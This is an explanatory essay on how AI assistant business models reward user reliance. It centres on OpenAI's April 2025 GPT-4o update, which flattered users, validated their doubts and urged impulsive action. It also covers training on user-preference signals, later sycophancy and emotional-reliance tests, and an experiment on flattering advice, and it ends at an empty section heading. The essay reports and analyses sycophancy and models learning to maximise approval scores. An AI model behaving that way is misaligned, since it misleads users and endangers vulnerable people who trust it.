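# How the business models of AI assistants reward user reliance

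## How AI assistants earn money and what reliance is worth

AI assistants are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in late 2022. Its main rivals are Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. People use them to draft letters, write software, make sense of lab results and choose what to buy, and most pay nothing. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that 50 million of ChatGPT's users were paying subscribers, or about one weekly user in eighteen (Malik, 2026, *ChatGPT reaches 900M weekly active users*).

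AI assistants' answers are often good and sometimes wrong, and the wrong ones tend to read as smoothly as the right ones. The companies that sell assistants earn more, directly or indirectly, when people use them more. This is true of most businesses and isn't a problem in itself, because a person who consults an accurate assistant all day may be much better off for it. The question is whether their income also rises when people accept answers they should have checked, and who bears the harm from the mistakes.

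### Reliance, trust and use

Reliance means using an assistant's output as a basis for belief or action, whether or not one checks it. A cook who asks how long to roast a chicken and sets the timer accordingly relies on the answer, even if they compare it with a cookbook first. Overreliance means accepting output that is wrong or unsuitable when checking or declining it would have been better. For example, a cook overrelies if the suggested time is too short and they serve the chicken half raw when they could have checked it with a meat thermometer.

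Overtrust is the belief that an assistant is more accurate or better-intentioned than it is. A traveller who thinks a chatbot always knows the current visa rules overtrusts it, even when its answer is right. Overtrust often causes overreliance, but either can occur alone. Someone in a hurry may know that a draft could contain errors and send it anyway, particularly if someone else will have to deal with them. Emotional dependence is a compulsive need for an assistant's comfort or company that crowds out other people. It is distinct from both, since a person can have it without overestimating the assistant's accuracy.

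Companies mostly measure use. Engagement is how much people use a product, counted in messages, time or active days. A student who sends forty messages the night before an exam is highly engaged that night. Retention is the share of users who come back, or of subscribers who renew, after a given period. If 100 people join a gym in January and 45 still pay the following January, its annual retention is 45%. Someone who asks one tax question every April for ten years adds to retention but very little to engagement.

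Executives have favoured both measures. Aravind Srinivas, who heads the AI search company Perplexity, said in an interview, Creator Economy's *Inside How Perplexity is Disrupting Google Search*, that daily queries were its most important metric and that nothing else really mattered. According to Stellar Moments' summary of another interview, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, was asked to divide 100 points among all possible metrics and put them all on long-term retention, reasoning that people who come back after three months have found "durable value". Neither metric shows whether users checked the answers they received.

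The last term is externality, a harm that falls on someone other than the parties whose decision caused it. If an assistant makes up a housing rule and a landlord cites it in a letter to a tenant, the landlord saves an hour of work, but the tenant spends a week finding out that the rule does not exist. A harm that users fail to foresee and suffer themselves, like the cook's food poisoning, is not an externality. The distinction matters because a remedy for one kind of harm does little for the other.

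### What each kind of income pays for

OpenAI uses most of the revenue models available to the industry. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, its finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), listed consumer and workplace subscriptions, usage-based pricing for developers and businesses, and a free tier supported by advertising and commerce. She added that licensing and outcome-based pricing might follow. Usage-based pricing charges by the amount of use, usually per token, the small unit of text that models read and write. Outcome-based pricing charges only when the product delivers a defined result.

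| Revenue stream | What the money buys | What raises the seller's income | What one more message does for the seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | A month's access, up to a cap | Renewal | Costs computing power and earns nothing directly |
| Usage-based pricing | Tokens or credits | Volume | Earns its price, less the computing power |
| Advertising | A place in front of the user, which the advertiser pays for | Frequent sessions, especially near a purchase | Costs computing power, and earns if it makes room for an advertisement |
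| Outcome-based pricing | A defined result, such as a resolved customer query | Results that meet the definition | Costs computing power and earns nothing until the result arrives |

The link between reliance and revenue is least obvious for the flat subscription. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month, stays for *n* months and sends *m* messages a month, each of which costs the seller *c* dollars in computing power. The seller's margin on that person is *n* × (20 − *mc*). Each extra message lowers the monthly margin, so heavier use raises the total only if it lengthens *n*, that is, if people who use the assistant more are also slower to cancel. In narrow accounting terms, the ideal subscriber seldom uses the product but can't imagine giving it up.

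Sellers therefore ration use. Michigan Public (2026) reported in June that free users of ChatGPT could send its default model ten messages every five hours before the service moved them to a weaker one, and that the $20 Plus plan allowed up to 1,280 messages a day. OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Plus* says that caps may vary, especially at times of high demand. The paid cap comes to more than one message a minute through a sixteen-hour day, so it restrains few people. The free cap also helps sell subscriptions, because the company offers the upgrade when the cap interrupts users, and those who rely on the tool feel the interruption most. Pam Dean, a user who spoke to Michigan Public, described running out of messages and being "stuck in the middle of something", and now subscribes to both ChatGPT and Claude.

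According to Stellar Moments, OpenAI intended ChatGPT as a free demonstration that it would wind down after a month, and put its GPT-4 model behind a paywall because serving it to everyone cost too much. The pricing still gives OpenAI an incentive to encourage reliance, even though, by this account, the company didn't plan it that way.

Under metered pricing, by contrast, each message brings in money. Anthropic is the largest case on record. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, drew on the prospectus for the company's stock-market listing, which put its revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.28 billion. About 80% of that came from businesses that pay by consumption. Serving tokens to customers cost $2.4 billion, or some 15 cents per dollar of revenue, excluding the much larger cost of developing new models. Extra volume is therefore very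 profitable at the margin. But this business is insecure, because many contracts let customers cut their use or leave with little or no notice, yet Anthropic has committed to at least $475 billion of future computing purchases. Metered customers also have a reason to economise that flat subscribers lack, because their bills grow with use.

Friar described income from developers and businesses as growing "in direct proportion to outcomes delivered". This is only loosely true, because customers pay by the token, and a wrong answer of 500 tokens costs as much as a right one of the same length. Outcome-based pricing would fit Friar's description better, provided that someone other than the seller decides whether the outcome was delivered.

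Advertising rewards frequent sessions, and Friar argues in the essay that it suits an assistant because people close to a decision value relevant options. Friar added that ads must be clearly labeled and useful and, more generally, that monetization that adds no value "does not belong".

### Habit, revenue and lost subscribers

The same essay contains the most direct statement from a seller about the worth of reliance. As AI systems move "from novelty to habit", Friar wrote, "usage becomes deeper and more persistent", and the resulting predictability strengthens the company's economics and supports long-term investment. OpenAI's finance chief thus expects habitual use to bring steadier revenue. Friar did not say or imply that the company wants people to stop checking answers, and the essay's examples are of useful work, such as people preparing for doctor's visits and engineers reasoning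 through code. But a habit is, more or less, something people do without deciding each time, so people who use an assistant out of habit may also stop deciding whether to check its answers.

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* also reported that groups of users increase their activity over time. It summarizes a study of 1.5 million conversations by OpenAI economists and David Deming of Harvard. Users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, and roughly 70% of consumer use was unrelated to work.

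The amount of money that depends on user reliance is harder to determine than headlines suggest. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 50% more than in the previous quarter and almost three times as much as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, explained that such figures usually extrapolate revenue from a recent period, even a single day, to twelve months; OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its own. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, described the calculation as combining current subscription income with a one-year projection of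 metered use.

By either description, the number had barely changed in two months and was about 20% below the company's internal expectations. Landymore wrote that insiders blamed customers who had not increased their spending, and put the company's third-quarter operating loss at $13.5 billion. OpenAI replied that it is "rapidly growing" and diversifying, and that the run rate of its business revenue had doubled in the third quarter.

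AI assistants have earned much of their revenue from subscriptions. *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that consumer subscriptions made up about 75% of OpenAI's revenue in 2024 and 60% at the start of 2026. The share has probably fallen since. Sacra, which tracks private companies, estimates that business customers accounted for more than half of OpenAI's revenue by the summer.

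Egan and colleagues also have the best evidence on how long subscribers stay. They identified payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among 114 billion anonymized American card transactions, made by 174 million consumers between January 2021 and April 2026. In April 2026, 2.9% of consumers paid at least one of the four, and 2.4% paid OpenAI. Annual retention ranged from 20% to 45% depending on the provider. OpenAI did best, keeping 77% of new payers after one month and about 45% after a year, while Netflix and Spotify kept close to 70% over a year, according to a Chinese summary of the study, 凤凰网's *哈佛研究：美国仅2.9%消费者为AI付费，ChatGPT等一年留存率暴跌超5成* (2026).

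*Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes the limits of these figures. The data leave out free users and company accounts. The main analysis includes only months in which a person made at least 20 card transactions, which reduces the sample to 82 million people. One of the study's four researchers is a paid consultant to Fiserv, the payments company that supplied the data, though that researcher states that Fiserv did not direct the work. A customer who cancels may also return later or pay through another channel. Still, the broad finding agrees with information leaked from OpenAI. In April, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relayed that the company had missed several monthly sales targets and that its rate of subscriber defection "remains a challenge".

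Low retention makes each reason for users to come back more valuable. If OpenAI kept subscribers as well as Netflix does, about 25 more of every 100 people who signed up for Plus would still be paying a year later, adding $500 a month in revenue. Raising the price is a poor alternative. Egan and colleagues estimate that a 10% increase would drive away 46% of a service's paying users, because consumers treat the main assistants as close substitutes. In *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026), Yumei Dou of the research firm InAI Capital says this squeezes flat subscriptions "from both sides", because substitution limits the price while use per customer surges.

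At the start of 2026, OpenAI forecast that tens of millions of subscribers would downgrade to ChatGPT Go, a cheaper plan with advertisements that costs $8 a month in the United States (Muppidi, *OpenAI Sees $8 ChatGPT Driving Consumer Subscribers to 122 Million This Year*). It expected Plus to shrink from 44 million subscribers to about 9 million and Go to grow from 3 million to 112 million, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI forecasts 80% drop in ChatGPT Plus as cheaper tier takes over* (2026). If these projections came true, subscription revenue from the two plans would change rather little (112 million people at $8 pay about as much as 44 million at $20, and Go costs less than $8 in many countries), so the growth would have to come from advertisers. That would reward OpenAI less for renewals and more for each session of use.

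### Why uncritical use can pay

Everything so far concerns heavy use. The following example uses hypothetical figures to show why uncritical use in particular might be profitable.

Suppose a person has a task worth *V* dollars and can hand it to an assistant. If the answer is right, the person gains *V*. If it is wrong and nobody catches the error, the person gains nothing and loses $100. Checking costs $4 and catches every error. The assistant is right 90% of the time, but the person believes it is right 98% of the time.

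To this user, an unchecked answer carries an expected loss of 2% of $100, or $2. Checking would cost $4, so the user skips it. The assistant then seems worth using whenever 0.98*V* is more than $2, that is, for any task worth over $2.04.

A well-calibrated user's belief matches the true 90%. An unchecked answer has an expected loss of $10, so this user spends $4 to check it. The user therefore hands over a task only when 0.9*V* is more than $4, which means the task must be worth more than $4.44.

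Overtrust leads users to hand over tasks worth between $2.04 and $4.44 that careful users would not, and every one of these tasks loses value on average. An unchecked $3 task has an expected benefit of $2.70 and expected damage of $10. Overtrust also does harm on more valuable tasks. An unchecked task must be worth more than $11.11 to produce a gain on average, so the overtrusting user loses on a $9 task from which the careful user would gain. On every task that both hand over, the overtrusting user ends up $6 worse off on average than the careful user.

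Suppose 100 such tasks come up, with values spread evenly between $0 and $10. The overtrusting user gives about 80 of them to the assistant and loses roughly $365 overall. The careful user gives it about 56 and gains roughly $139. The seller sees only how many tasks each user gives the assistant. Under metered pricing, the overtrusting user brings in over 40% more revenue if the tasks are of similar length. Under advertising, that user opens more sessions. Under a flat subscription, the 24 additional tasks add a small cost, which the seller recovers if someone who uses the assistant for nearly everything is less likely to cancel.

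In this example, how much the user relies on the assistant depends on how accurate they believe it is, but the value of that use depends on its actual accuracy. A seller could reach the same 80 tasks by raising accuracy to 98%, and the user would then be right to skip the check and would benefit from doing so. The seller could also leave accuracy at 90% while the user continues to believe it is 98%, which would bring in the same income without any spending on research.

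Overtrust may not always raise use. A person who checks answers by asking the assistant follow-up questions sends more messages than one who does not, and a person who has lost $100 to a bad answer may stop sending any. The example shows that a seller who counts only use has no financial reason to correct the belief. It does not show that the seller has a financial reason to create the belief, and it is not evidence about the seller's motives.

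Users may also skip checking without any mistaken belief if other people bear most of the loss. Suppose a user knows that the assistant is right only 90% of the time, but bears just 20% of the $100 damage when it is wrong, with the rest falling on a client, a patient or a stranger. The user's own expected loss from an unchecked answer is 10% of $20, or $2 as before, so the $4 check is still not worth making for the user. On a $10 task, the user expects to gain $9 and lose $2, for a net gain of $7, compared with $5 after checking. Other people's expected loss is $8, so the unchecked task loses $1 overall, whereas a checked answer would have gained $5.

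Both users skip the check because the loss they take into account has fallen from $10 to $2, but the remedies differ. The overtrusting user would start checking after learning that accuracy was below 96%. The user who passes most of the damage on to others already knows the accuracy, so a warning label will not help. That user will start checking only if made legally responsible for more than 40% of the loss.

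### OpenAI's case for counting return visits

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI wrote that its goal is not to hold people's attention, and that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It added, "Often, less time in the product is a sign it worked." The company does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they found ChatGPT useful. It also argued that its interests match its users', since people whom ChatGPT really helps will want it to do more for them and will subscribe for the long term.

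This argument is probably right for much of what people do with assistants. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula finds out within seconds whether it works, and if the formulas keep failing, that person can easily switch to another assistant. The overtrusting user in the example expects one or two errors in 80 tasks and gets about eight. If each error promptly shows up as a $100 loss, the user will stop believing in 98% accuracy within the month and will either become more careful or leave. In such cases, retention does track quality. The card data offer some support for this. Egan and colleagues found that switching rises around major model releases, which suggests that paying customers notice when a better product appears.

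But the argument depends on users being able to tell whether they were helped. Economists use the term credence goods for things whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using them, such as a car repair that may or may not have been necessary. Much advice is like that. OpenAI's post gives the examples of a user who wants to understand lab results and one preparing for a difficult conversation with a boss. A reassuring misreading of the lab results may go unnoticed for years, and the user may never trace the harm back to the answer. Until then, the user may return just as they would after a correct reading. Nordqvist makes a related point about the card data, which can show that somebody paid but not how satisfied they were with an answer or whether it was true. Nobody has established how much use is of this kind. The 49% of messages that ask for information or advice include many questions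 whose answers a user can test immediately.

The argument fails when the loss falls on others, even if the user's judgement is perfect. The well-calibrated user who makes $7 on a $10 task has good reason to return and to renew. That user's goals are aligned with OpenAI's, but the people who bear the expected $8 of damage are not part of the arrangement.

OpenAI conceded part of this in the same post. An update earlier in 2025 had made the model too agreeable, so that it sometimes said what sounded nice instead of what was helpful, which researchers call sycophancy. The company withdrew the update, changed how it uses feedback, and said it was improving how it measures long-term usefulness, not just whether people liked an answer in the moment. It also introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. These reminders address time spent, but they do little for a user who accepts a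 wrong answer in a two-minute session and leaves satisfied.

The difficulty is practical as much as financial, because companies also choose between models using user signals, which are records of what people liked or did. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to random groups of users and compares what they do. If one version is more accurate and another only seems more accurate, and users cannot tell the difference, the company cannot tell from return visits either. A company that keeps whichever version brings more people back may then unintentionally pick the one that users wrongly trust.

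## ChatGPT's April 2025 update

OpenAI made a choice of this kind in April 2025, when deciding which new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, to release. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company picked the version that test users had liked best, discovered over a weekend that it flattered people absurdly, and withdrew it. Outsiders seldom learn much about how an AI company chooses between models, but in this case OpenAI published two explanations within about a week of the release. Late in the year, reporters from The New York Times and The Wall Street Journal also spoke to employees who had worked on the model.

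### How the update passed its tests

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the second and longer of OpenAI's explanations, describes how the company makes an update. Engineers start with a base model, which has learned to predict text but not to behave like an assistant, and fine-tune it on examples of ideal responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model responds to prompts, the training system scores the responses, and the model is adjusted slightly to make high-scoring responses more likely. Each score combines several reward signals, which reflect whether the answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour), and whether users like it. How the model ends up behaving depends on how much weight engineers give each signal.

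The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI considered these ratings often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the company concluded that its changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It did not specify what that signal was.

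Adding a new signal can weaken an old one, even if the old one is unchanged, because only their relative weights matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user proposes a bad business idea and the model can answer candidly or flatteringly. The candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on users' thumbs ratings, while the flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If thumbs ratings carry 20% of the weight, the candid answer scores 0.74 overall and the flattering one 0.58. If engineers raise that weight to 40%, the candid answer's lead narrows, with scores of 0.68 and 0.66.

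Suppose they also improve the model's memory of past conversations, so that it can tailor its compliments, and users score the flattering answer at 1.0. With thumbs ratings weighted at 20%, the candid answer still wins by 0.74 to 0.60. With both changes, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.68 and training begins to push the model towards it, a problem that an engineer testing each change separately would have missed.

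OpenAI's early assessment was that changes to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data might have combined to make ChatGPT more sycophantic. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that memory increased it broadly.

OpenAI then tested the finished update in several ways. Offline evaluations used fixed sets of questions to measure the model's mathematics, coding, conversation and personality. Safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly concerned harm that a malicious user might do. Experienced employees also talked to the model in what OpenAI called "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users tried it in an A/B test, which compared thumbs ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. OpenAI did not require a model to pass a sycophancy test before release, although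 the Model Spec discouraged sycophancy and staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

The A/B test was particularly unlikely to catch the fault because it measured users' approval, which engineers had also used, in part, to train the model. A model that has learned to win thumbs-up will do well on a count of thumbs-up whether or not its answers have improved, and its score would rise as the new signal distorted its behaviour further.

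### HH and GG

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes the argument inside the company. The New York Times article draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of whom spoke with OpenAI's approval and others anonymously. Engineers made many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. According to four employees, users in the A/B test preferred the responses of one version, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

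Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH did too much to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

OpenAI gave a slightly different account. It wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, though some had felt that the behaviour was slightly off. The two accounts may be compatible, since gushing is partly a matter of tone, but neither makes clear how plainly the people who made the decision heard the objection. In both accounts, OpenAI then weighed its testers' unease against good numbers and followed the numbers, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a blog post about the report, also thought this was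 the biggest mistake.

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality". Complaints came at once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that when someone mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI described more serious behaviour, saying the model had validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late on Sunday the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

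That previous version, which staff called GG, dated from late March. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI did not want to go back further, because GG had brought gains in mathematics, science and coding, so it replaced one version that Altman had called too sycophantic with another. It also adjusted the system prompt of the model that stayed in service, but OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for a later model, that system prompts affect a model's output less than further training does.

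An earlier sign of trouble came in March, when Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no one ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman forwarded the emails to colleagues and asked them to look into it. These people were delighted, so they would have counted as successes in any tally of satisfied users.

GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model until August. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. Cases collected by reporters can't show how often ChatGPT causes such crises, or whether these people would have become ill anyway. OpenAI regards the question as open, and families have taken it to court. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users, about 560,000 people, showed possible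 signs of psychosis or mania. That estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT was the cause either, and it is based on conversations after the default model changed in August.

### Training on millions of choices

OpenAI first blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. In both of its reports, it treats the April update as the point where the balance went wrong. The Wall Street Journal report *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) traced the approach further back. The blogger Jonathan Low (2025) reposted it under the title *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

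Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed people two answers to the same question and asked which they preferred. OpenAI turned the choices into a training signal that staff called local user preference optimization, or LUPO. According to people who worked on GPT-4o, the company had used such signals heavily on versions of it before the model's release in May 2024.

These versions improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but they did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two models and vote for one. Schechner and colleagues also report that the approach significantly raised the number of daily users, a rise that one person who worked on the model called a "'wow' bump". Nobody has published the figure, and some of the rise may have come from other improvements to GPT-4o. The answers may still have improved in ways that the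 science tests didn't measure. Most people don't ask ChatGPT to do science, and they may have been choosing clearer explanations or better emails.

Training on majority preferences can make a model always do what users only slightly prefer. Suppose 55 of every 100 users prefer the warmer of two answers. A model trained only to win as many comparisons as possible will give the warmer answer every time, including to the 45 who dislike it. It will do so even when the warmer answer is less accurate, unless another signal penalises the inaccuracy. This may partly explain why HH won its A/B test yet infuriated so many people.

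Some employees had warned that relying too much on user signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept using the signals in later updates because GPT-4o had done so well with users. One person who worked on the model told the Journal that the method amounted to training it "to copy the users", and that the company could then "max out the score".

This history makes it less likely that the April thumbs signal was the whole explanation. If it were, going back to the March version should have fixed the problem, but Altman's remark implies that it did not. OpenAI's two reports also seem inconsistent. In the first, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as one of the signals it uses to teach its models, but in the second it said the update had introduced a reward based on them. Willison was surprised that the company had collected this data for years and apparently not used it in this way before.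 Perhaps OpenAI was already using choices between pairs of answers and added the thumbs reward in April. In that case, HH was an unusually bad result of a method that OpenAI had been using for about a year.

### GPT-5 and the complaints about it

OpenAI trained GPT-5, which it released in August 2025, directly against sycophancy. It scored the model's responses for sycophancy in conversations that resembled real use, and used the score as a reward signal. OpenAI reported that the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on a fixed set of test conversations, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests with real users, sycophantic responses were 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

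These are large improvements, and the measurements on real traffic matter more than the fixed test, because a model may learn to satisfy a scoring method without losing the underlying habit. But the percentages are relative, and OpenAI did not publish the starting rate. User preferences still influenced GPT-5's router, which decides whether a fast or a slower model should answer. OpenAI trained it on how often users preferred a response and when they switched models, along with measured correctness.

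Many users disliked GPT-5's colder tone, and Schechner and colleagues report that their complaints led Altman to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers. One user told Altman on Reddit that the strong bonds people had formed with GPT-4o were "a measure of success", and called the old model a friend and companion.

Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction, as OpenAI had proposed in its first report, would have favoured the old model, because these users had been happy with GPT-4o for months. Their complaint was partly fair, since a model can be warm without endorsing bad ideas, and someone who misses a friendly tone isn't necessarily asking for flattery. But OpenAI had changed both warmth and flattery at once, so it couldn't tell from a complaint about coldness which one the user missed.

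Restoring the model also made commercial sense for OpenAI. Some of the people who wanted it back were subscribers, who could cancel, and limiting it to subscribers gave people who liked it a reason to keep paying. OpenAI said it restored the model because some of these users needed more time to move their work to the new one and preferred the old one's warmth.

### "Code orange" and "code red"

OpenAI declared a "code orange", an internal emergency, over sycophancy in the spring of 2025 and another over growth that October. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told all employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

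OpenAI also continued its safety work. In the same month, it made changes to GPT-5 that, by its own measure, cut responses that broke its mental health guidelines by 65%. Altman then wrote that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again and let users choose among personalities. A spokesperson, Hannah Wong, called the aim "healthy engagement" and repeated the company's argument for counting return visits.

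In early December Altman went further and declared a "code red". Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI on LM Arena, and Anthropic had edged ahead among corporate customers. Altman's memo told staff to pause side projects for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT, above all through "better use of user signals". One goal he gave was that "we should be at the top of things like LM arena" (quoted in Schechner et al.). The memo also called for more personalization, which lets ChatGPT draw on past conversations and mirror a person's tone.

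OpenAI had therefore returned, seven months after withdrawing HH, to the kind of data that had misled it. The company answered that it now knew how to use this data. A spokeswoman said that OpenAI balances user feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing, so that it can improve ChatGPT's warmth "without it becoming overly agreeable". It had also changed its training to keep feedback from having too much influence. This position is reasonable, since user signals contain information about what helps people, and an assistant that ignored them would probably be worse. Judging whether the approach worked requires measuring sycophancy in the models that followed.

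Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, described the code red as an ordinary way of "forcing company focus", as Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says 'code red' will force the company to focus*. Advertising was one of the projects it delayed. ChatGPT therefore had no advertisements in April, so extra visits from free users brought in no money directly. Daily use was more immediately valuable for showing investors that the product was growing, and for the subscriptions and advertising it might lead to later.

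On 13 February 2026 OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT, though developers could still use it. OpenAI (2026) announced that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that feedback from people who liked it had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If OpenAI counted from its roughly 900 million weekly users, 0.1% would be 900,000 people, and if only subscribers could choose the model, about one subscriber in 55 chose it each day. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described a revolt among these users, again partly over the newer model's colder personality, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision.

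### What OpenAI now publishes about sycophancy

After the April 2025 update, OpenAI promised to include sycophancy tests in its release process. It also said it would treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B test results looked good. The GPT-5 system card included the sycophancy scores described above. More recent system cards have tended to cover related problems instead.

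In October 2025 OpenAI introduced tests of how its models respond to signs of mental illness and to users who rely on them emotionally. In the current tests, simulated users try to draw the model into bad responses over a long conversation, and the score is the share of the model's messages that stay within policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, reports that the new default model for Plus and Pro subscribers scored 0.961 on emotional reliance, against 0.989 for the model it replaced. The share of messages that broke the policy therefore rose from 1.1% to 3.9%. OpenAI considered the two models comparable on this test, which is deliberately difficult, and saw no increase in such responses during trials with real users.

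The same card has results for factual errors. One test set consists of conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a mistake, so it can contain only mistakes that users noticed. For another set, of difficult medical, legal and financial questions, a separate model with web access looks for the errors, so the results do not depend on users' complaints. On all the sets, the new subscriber model made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.5 Instant.

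Neither that card nor OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) contains a sycophancy score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has a long section on alignment, including tests of whether the model misleads users about coding work, but no heading for sycophancy. The published tests are poor substitutes, because a model can praise a hopeless business plan without stating a false fact or encouraging the user to depend on it emotionally. OpenAI may well still run the test it promised, but without a published score, outsiders cannot use the cards to tell whether the renewed use of user signals made later models more sycophantic than GPT-5.

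### Growth, faulty measurement or competition

OpenAI attributes the April update's sycophancy to a measurement error, saying that it had no release test for sycophancy and misread the approval of its test users. Employees also described an accident. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Joanne Jang, then head of Model Behavior, as saying that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used feedback, and reports that Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer, blamed unintended effects of the system message. The quick withdrawal supports this account. So does the crudeness of the flattery, since a company that wanted to flatter its users for profit would presumably have done it less conspicuously.

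Sycophancy was already a known problem, so the missing test still needs explaining. A researcher had described the risk of sycophantic models in 2021, and Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

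Early in 2023 OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company, which it later bought, to track how often people used ChatGPT each hour, day, week and month. Turley recalled that some colleagues had asked why it mattered whether people used it. By April 2025 OpenAI could see that one version of a model brought more people back each day than another, but it had no comparable way to measure flattery. OpenAI had built better tools for measuring what it wanted to increase than for measuring what might go wrong, and this favoured HH whether or not anyone wanted flattery.

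OpenAI deliberately pursued growth in the sense that it openly sought return visits, and employees describe leaders who knew of an objection but gave more weight to the metrics. However, neither newspaper reported that any manager had asked for a more flattering model or released HH because it was sycophantic. More evidence may emerge, because a coalition of 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

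Competition explains OpenAI's decisions in the autumn better than it explains the April update. Turley and Altman both cited rivals when they called for more growth, and pressure from Google is the most obvious reason why OpenAI returned to user signals so soon after they had embarrassed the company. There is less evidence that competition shaped the April update, beyond how closely staff watched LM Arena. Competition also need not lead to flattery. A company can compete on accuracy, speed or price, and OpenAI was working on speed and reliability too. Competition rewards flattery only to the extent that users choose it when they compare products.

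On balance, measurement error best explains how HH was released, and the pursuit of return visits best explains why the error ran in that direction. The decision to keep GG is harder to classify. The reason OpenAI gave, gains in mathematics and coding, concerns product quality and may be the whole reason.

The withdrawal of HH, the April update, is good evidence for OpenAI's claim that its interests match its users'. Vocal users complained in public, and the company withdrew the update within days, without needing a regulator to intervene, though the episode damaged its reputation. But HH's flattery was blatant enough for people to joke about. OpenAI put GG, whose flattery was milder, back into service. The people who wrote to Altman in March were not complaining. When vocal users next forced the company to change course, in August, they wanted the more agreeable model back. Public complaint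 is therefore a better check on flattery that annoys users than on flattery they enjoy.

It is also uncertain how much of HH's success was due to flattery. HH differed from earlier versions in its manner, its memory and the freshness of its data, and engineers had been trying to improve its science and coding. Users may have come back for any of these reasons, and an A/B test between two complete products cannot separate them. Isolating the effect of flattery would require an experiment in which people use assistants that differ only in how readily they agree.

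## Experiments on flattering advice

In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave people advice about quarrels from versions of one model that differed mainly in whether they took the user's side. People who got the flattering version were more certain that they had been right and less willing to make up with the other person. Yet they rated that version more highly and said they were more likely to use it again. If users generally behave this way, a company that follows their preferences will end up selling worse advice, and a rival with better advice will lose customers. Later experiments support only part of that conclusion.

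### Advice about quarrels

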